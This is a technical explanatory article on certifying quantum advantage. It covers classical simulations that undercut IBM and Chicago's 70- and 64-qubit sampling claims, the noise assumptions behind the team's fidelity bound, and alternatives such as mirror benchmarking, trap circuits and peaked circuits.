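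The IBM and Chicago team posted a second 64-qubit circuit in response to the classical results. Its first half has 35 T gates, 34 of them independent. The best order that Qiu and colleagues found has width 61, so the table would occupy about 18 exabytes. The team used seven checks on this circuit, compared with 12 on the first, and the fidelity bound fell from 0.349 to 0.162. This is consistent with a trade-off between checks and early T gates, but the circuits also differ in other ways, and two examples cannot establish how much each early T gate lowers the fidelity.

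### What became of the hardness claim

In July, IBM announced a computation that it said was beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods. A classical calculation refuted that claim for the chain in August. Scoring the strings took 256 GPUs longer than the quantum computer took to produce them, but many companies and universities could run a calculation of 159 GPU-hours. The claim failed more clearly for the ring, because a single server with eight GPUs drew better samples than the quantum computer in the same time.

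Both simulations used structure that the team's estimates had missed. The chain simulation used the open ends together with the simple form of the CZ gate, and the ring simulation used the late position of the T gates. Qiu and colleagues recommend that future experimenters calculate the number of independent early T gates and the early entanglement before running a circuit. A classical computer can calculate both efficiently.

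The new classical methods still take exponential time, so the results do not refute the theoretical case for hardness, which concerns how the work grows with the number of qubits. For undoped circuits, the memory needed for one sample rises from 256 GiB at 70 qubits to 8 TiB at 80 and 256 TiB at 90. Qiu and colleagues expect their method to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits.

Whether larger circuits would restore the quantum computer's lead depends on its noise. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of checks, at least a certain fraction of runs will pass, however large the circuit is. Even if noise made the outcomes of 12 checks random, all 12 would be 0 in one run out of 4,096, and that run would pass. But the fidelity of the runs that pass keeps falling as the circuit grows, so a fair comparison should hold fidelity fixed. Efficient classical algorithms already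 exist for some kinds of noisy circuit.

The second 64-qubit circuit is now the main test. Qiu and colleagues, who last checked the tracker on 24 November, left open whether it would withstand other attacks. A better contraction order or a different method could still make it feasible to simulate classically, as happened with the ring eleven days after it appeared.

### How far the scores support the fidelity bound

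The outside scores are the first measurements that include all the T gates. They also confirm that the classical calculations were for the same circuits that the quantum computer ran. If a program had computed the wrong probabilities, or if the processor had run a different circuit, the score would have been close to 0. The scores were 13 standard errors above 0 for the chain and 11 for the ring.

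Comparing the scores directly with the bounds is slightly misleading, because misread bits lower a DFE fidelity more than an XEB score. The undoped circuit, for example, had an XEB score of 0.466(31) but a DFE fidelity of 0.37(2). Removing the readout errors from both makes the comparison fairer. If bits are misread independently and a string with any misread bit scores 0 on average, dividing the XEB score by the share of correctly read strings estimates the state's fidelity before readout.

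| | 70-qubit chain | 64-qubit ring |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for the doped circuit | 0.284 | 0.349 |
| Outside score of the hardware's strings | 0.350(27), logarithmic | 0.390(34), linear |
| Estimated share of strings without misread bits | 68% | 76% |
| Score corrected for readout errors | 0.51(4) | 0.51(4) |
| Reference fidelity corrected for readout errors | 0.57(2) | 0.55(2) |

Both corrected scores are well above the bounds. They are somewhat lower than the corrected fidelities of the reference circuits, but the differences are at most about 1.4 standard errors. The theorem allows a small loss from doping, and chance could account for the rest.

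The outside scores also rule out a large loss from faults that only T gates cause. By the same rough calculation as for the team's internal tests, Z faults at 0.06% of the ring's T gates would have lowered its score by two standard errors. For the chain, which has more T gates, a rate of 0.04% would have been enough. The internal XEB test with 75 T gates could detect only a rate of about 0.3%, and the more sensitive internal test used S gates instead of T gates.

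The XEB scores support the bound but are not a second proof of it, because a score equals a fidelity only under XEB's assumptions about the noise. The scores are most convincing together with the bound, because the two depend on different assumptions. An error in the theorem about harmless faults would not affect the XEB scores, and the DFE measurement does not rely on XEB's assumptions.

The people who did the calculations were also independent enough for the agreement to count as evidence. Manabe, Gu and Pan joined the team's paper only after they had analyzed the chain, and they published the amplitudes they had computed. Neither Renaud nor any member of the Qiu group co-wrote the team's paper. The Qiu group's sampler shares its contraction code with Renaud's program, so an error in that code could affect both. To check for such errors, Qiu and colleagues compared their results with direct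 simulations of 168 small circuits and with an independent contraction of the full ring.

No such test exists yet for the second 64-qubit circuit. Until somebody can compute its output probabilities, its fidelity bound of 0.162 depends entirely on the team's theorem and measurements.

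## What the fidelity bound assumes and whom it can convince

The bound of 0.349 depends on four assumptions about the processor's noise. The evidence for these assumptions is good for ordinary hardware noise, mainly because of the tests with S gates and the scores that outside groups later computed. None of this evidence protects against a dishonest operator. The bound can persuade someone who trusts how the processor works and what its operators recorded, but not someone who receives only bitstrings.

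### Four assumptions about the noise

The theorem that links the two circuits assumes random Pauli faults, equal noise in both circuits and noiseless T gates. The estimate that doping lowers fidelity by at most about 0.010 also assumes that the noise is not tuned to the particular circuit.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| After twirling, noise acts as random Pauli faults | In a 16-qubit simulation, systematic errors cost no more fidelity than the limit for Pauli faults | Errors that link distant qubits may survive the twirling |
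| Both circuits meet the same noise | The team mixed their runs, and the syndromes agreed | A phase shift changes the path of a pulse and could change its noise |
| T gates add no noise | T gates need no pulse, and S gates at the same positions did not lower the fidelity | S gates would not reveal a fault that only 45-degree shifts cause |
| The noise is not tuned to the circuit | No known mechanism would tune it | No set of tests covers every possible correlation |

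The Pauli assumption allows faults to be frequent, to differ from qubit to qubit and to affect several qubits or layers together. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge one weak point, long-range crosstalk, in which a gate disturbs distant qubits. They reduced this risk for single-qubit gates by giving every qubit a random phase reference at the start of each run, which averages out systematic crosstalk.

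### Faults that only the T gates cause

Martiel and colleagues name two kinds of noise that would defeat their method. In one, each T gate sometimes adds an unwanted Z. The checks miss these faults by design, and they would not lower the reference fidelity either, because the reference circuit has no T gates.

Suppose that each T gate adds a Z in 1% of runs and that any such fault ruins the run. Only about 4% of runs would have no fault at any of the 314 T gates. The doped circuit's fidelity would fall from 0.38 to about 0.016, but the team would still have calculated a bound of 0.349.

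The team replies that both kinds of noise seem physically unrealistic, and that both would have failed its tests using DFE with a few T gates and XEB with 75. The physical argument is strong, since a T gate is only a change of phase in the control software. But the tests could have missed small faults. A fault rate of 0.1% per T gate would have gone unnoticed with 75 T gates, yet it would have cut the fidelity with 314 T gates to about 0.28, well below the supposed lower bound.

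The test with S gates and the outside score of the fully doped ring rule out most of these smaller faults, because both involve all 314 positions. The ring's fidelity was 0.38(1) both with and without S gates.

The team had already removed the T gates that amounted to Z rotations just before measurement, where XEB could miss a Z fault. Most of the ring's T gates come late in the circuit, but a Z fault at one of the remaining positions should still change the output strings, so XEB can detect it.

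### Faults that hide in the reference circuit

The other dangerous kind of noise consists mostly of harmless faults, which leave the reference state unchanged but can damage the doped one. For example, an X fault might occur on a qubit just before a T position, and a second X fault just after the √X gate that follows.

- In the reference circuit, X commutes with √X, so the two faults cancel. The state is perfect and no check reacts.
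- In the doped circuit, the T gate lies between the faults. Because XTX equals T† up to a phase, the qubit turns by 45 degrees in the wrong direction.

If such pairs struck many T positions in every run, the reference circuit could keep its fidelity of 0.38 while the doped circuit's fell toward 0. The theorem would still hold, because every good run of the reference circuit would contain a harmless fault, so the loss to subtract would be the full 0.38, leaving a bound of 0. But the estimated loss of 0.010 would be wrong. That estimate comes from simulations that varied only the strength of the noise and the balance between X, Y and Z.

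Martiel and colleagues answer that this noise would have to be correlated with global properties of the circuit, not just with its gates or their arrangement. The example supports them. The circuit has an S gate before the √X at about half of the positions, chosen at random. There the two X faults leave a Z fault instead of cancelling, and this usually damages the reference state too. The pairs would therefore have to occur away from the S gates to stay hidden, and at the 314 T positions, among the 4,672 places where a data qubit leaves a CZ layer, to do harm. Both S and T gates exist only as phase shifts in software, so it is not obvious how a hardware fault could depend on where they are.

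The test with S gates can reveal many of the hidden pairs, because an S gate at a T position turns them into harmful Z faults. The measured fidelity did not change in that test. The test with Z gates could not have revealed the pairs, because XZX equals Z up to a sign. Noise that invalidated the bound would have to leave both the reference circuit and the version with S gates unharmed, and still produce good XEB scores with all the T gates in place. Such noise is possible in principle but very unlikely.

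### Comparison with XEB and mirror benchmarking

XEB requires ideal probabilities and assumes that noise is weak, uniform and independent. The new bound needs neither, but it requires a circuit with a Clifford skeleton and T gates that add no noise. XEB doesn't need noiseless T gates because it scores the output of the doped circuit itself.

Mirror benchmarking, which runs a circuit and then its inverse, also avoids classical simulation. *Measuring the Capabilities of Quantum Computers* (2020) introduced a way to turn any circuit that a user chooses into such a test. Mayer, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mirror benchmarking and demonstration on a quantum computer*, worked out what the success rate reveals when the layers are random. After L layers and their L inverses, the probability of getting the original string back is

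p(L) = A f u^(L−1) + B,

where A and B depend on how well the processor prepares and measures qubits, and f is closely related to the fidelity of one layer. The decay rate u, called the unitarity, measures how systematic the errors are. If they are perfectly systematic, they cancel, so u is 1 and the success rate does not fall at all.

Random Pauli gates prevent this cancellation, but u then gives only a range for the fidelity. On ten trapped-ion qubits, Mayer and colleagues measured u = 0.938(4), which puts the fidelity of one layer between 0.938 and 0.969. Multiplying over 32 layers gives a range of roughly 0.13 to 0.37. Their proof also assumes that every layer has the same errors. They call this assumption unrealistic but say it often works well in practice.

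A later variant estimates the fidelity of one chosen circuit. It compares three sets of mirror circuits to separate the circuit's errors from those of its inverse, as *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) explains. In principle, this could test the ring with all its T gates in place. But if the inverse half lost the same fraction of runs to post-selection as the first half, only about one run in 7 million would survive. At 4,000 runs per second, collecting as many accepted runs as the team used for DFE would take about five months.

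### Who has to trust the machine

Martiel and colleagues call their bound device dependent, because it relies on knowledge of how the processor works. A reader has to believe that the processor ran both circuits as described, that it performed the T gates as phase shifts, and that the team reported the results honestly.

A dishonest operator without a quantum computer could fake all the evidence. The reference circuit is easy to simulate, so an ordinary computer could generate realistic syndromes and stabilizer measurements that average 0.38. For the doped circuit, the operator could submit 1,389 random bit strings. The calculated bound would be the same as for a real experiment. Publishing the data would let outsiders repeat the calculation but would not show where the data came from.

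Computing the ideal probabilities would expose the fraud, because coin tosses score about 0. Outside groups have now computed them for the ring, and IBM's strings passed. But a good score no longer proves that a quantum computer produced the strings, because a classical computer can now produce strings that score higher.

Many customers of cloud services may trust the provider to run their circuits but doubt that the hardware is accurate enough. The bound suits them well because they can choose the circuit, add the checks, mix the runs and calculate the bound without relying on the provider's own accuracy figures.

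Press coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. The full headline of TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026) credits the team with "proving the answer was correct", but sampling has no single correct answer. When the article appeared, the hard circuit was still the 70-qubit chain, whose bound of 0.284 allows up to 72% of the accepted runs to have ended in a wrong state. The team proved that a certain fidelity follows from its measurements if the noise meets the assumptions.

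In the same article, Bill Fefferman more carefully described the work as "increasing confidence that the quantum computer is solving a computationally hard problem". The confidence in the quantum state has held up, but classical simulations have since weakened the case that either circuit is computationally hard.

### Trap circuits and error-corrected computers

A related method lets clients check computations they send to a quantum server that may cheat. The client mixes the real computation with trap circuits whose results it already knows. The server cannot tell which circuits are traps. In the IBM runs, the circuits could be told apart, because anyone who controls the processor can see whether the angles are 0 or 45 degrees. A method called accreditation uses trap circuits to check for noise rather than cheating and, like the IBM and Chicago method, gives a lower bound on fidelity.

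*Magic-Free Certification of Logical Error Rates in Universal Fault-Tolerant Circuits* (Porta-San Miguel, Panahiyan and Jaksch, 2026) presents traps for error-corrected computers. These machines usually perform a T gate by consuming a specially prepared "magic" state. The traps replace each magic state with a stabilizer state, much as the reference circuit replaces each 45-degree angle with 0. They also rely on similar assumptions, namely that noise consists of random Pauli faults and that magic states are no noisier than their replacements.

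Unlike the ring's bound, this one needs no allowance for harmless faults. The traps use different input states and test X, Y and Z on every logical qubit, so any error that remains after correction shows up in some of them. The number of trap runs grows in proportion to the number of logical qubits and does not depend on the actual error rate. Porta-San Miguel and colleagues estimate that a user would need 1 to 10 million runs to certify one building block of a factoring computation to an error rate below 0.1%. They have tested the method only in simulation.

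Error-corrected computers also produce syndromes continually, which can serve as evidence. *In-situ benchmarking of fault-tolerant quantum circuits. I. Clifford circuits* (Xiao, Hangleiter and colleagues, 2026) uses syndromes to estimate how often each kind of Pauli fault occurs, then simulates those faults to predict how often the corrected result is wrong. The verifier has to trust the syndromes and a model in which each fault affects only a few qubits.

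They tested the method on existing data from a Harvard neutral-atom processor, which had prepared an entangled state of four logical qubits, each encoded in seven atoms. The predicted fidelities agreed well with direct measurements. In simulations, 3,000 samples were enough to estimate an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. Observing such rare errors directly would take roughly 100 billion runs.

The method would not work for IBM's ring. Xiao and colleagues proved that syndromes determine the error rate only if no single fault or pair of faults can both escape detection and change the result. The ring's checks miss 7% of single faults. So far, the method also covers only Clifford circuits, which are easy to simulate. In November 2026, the group was still preparing a second paper on circuits that are hard to simulate classically.

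### Trusting only the measurements

Ringbauer, Hinsche and colleagues measured the fidelity of their sampled states directly, without a reference circuit, in a trapped-ion experiment (*Verifiable measurement-based quantum random sampling with trapped ions*, 2023; journal version 2025). They prepared cluster states, which are graph states on a rectangular grid. They then rotated each qubit about the Z axis by a random multiple of 45 degrees and measured it in the X basis.

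Because the rotations come last and act on one qubit at a time, each generator of the final state is still the product of a rotated X on one qubit and a Z on each of its neighbors. The experimenters could therefore use DFE on the same state they sampled from. In the ring, by contrast, CZ gates follow the T gates and help turn the stabilizers into sums of very many Pauli operations. The ion experiment requires no assumptions about noise during state preparation, and the verifier has to trust only the single-qubit measurements, which the team tested separately.

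The largest cluster had 4 × 4 qubits, which is easy to simulate. An n × m cluster corresponds roughly to a circuit with n qubits and m layers, so 50 qubits and 50 layers would require a cluster of 2,500 qubits. The experimenters can avoid trapping that many ions at once by measuring one row, resetting its ions and reusing them for a later row, which reduces the minimum to n + 1 ions. Ringbauer and colleagues demonstrated this by making a 2 × 3 cluster with four ions.

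Leaving the rotations until the end can also help a classical simulator. IBM's undoped 70-qubit circuit has the same structure, and Qiu and colleagues sampled it exactly.

### Strings that anyone can check

Someone who does not trust the machine at all needs evidence of correctness from the output itself. Interactive proofs, in which a classical verifier sends challenges to the quantum computer, can provide this evidence in principle, but Ringbauer and colleagues note that these proofs place large demands on the hardware.

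Other schemes hide a secret structure in the circuit, which the verifier knows and can use to check the strings. The verifier no longer has to trust the operator, but does have to assume that no classical algorithm can find the secret. Qiu and colleagues report that this assumption failed for the first such scheme, which used a restricted type of circuit called instantaneous quantum polynomial-time (IQP). Researchers extracted the hidden structure with a classical algorithm.

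Peaked circuits concentrate much of their output on a single string. Whoever designed the circuit knows the string, so they can recognize a correct answer immediately. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page lists three solutions to one such circuit, all with a score of 100%. One from IBM took 633 seconds on the IBM Boston processor, which also ran the ring, and 197 seconds on an ordinary computer. The other two didn't use a quantum computer. BlueQubit's took 2,400 seconds on one GPU, and IBM's took 38 seconds.
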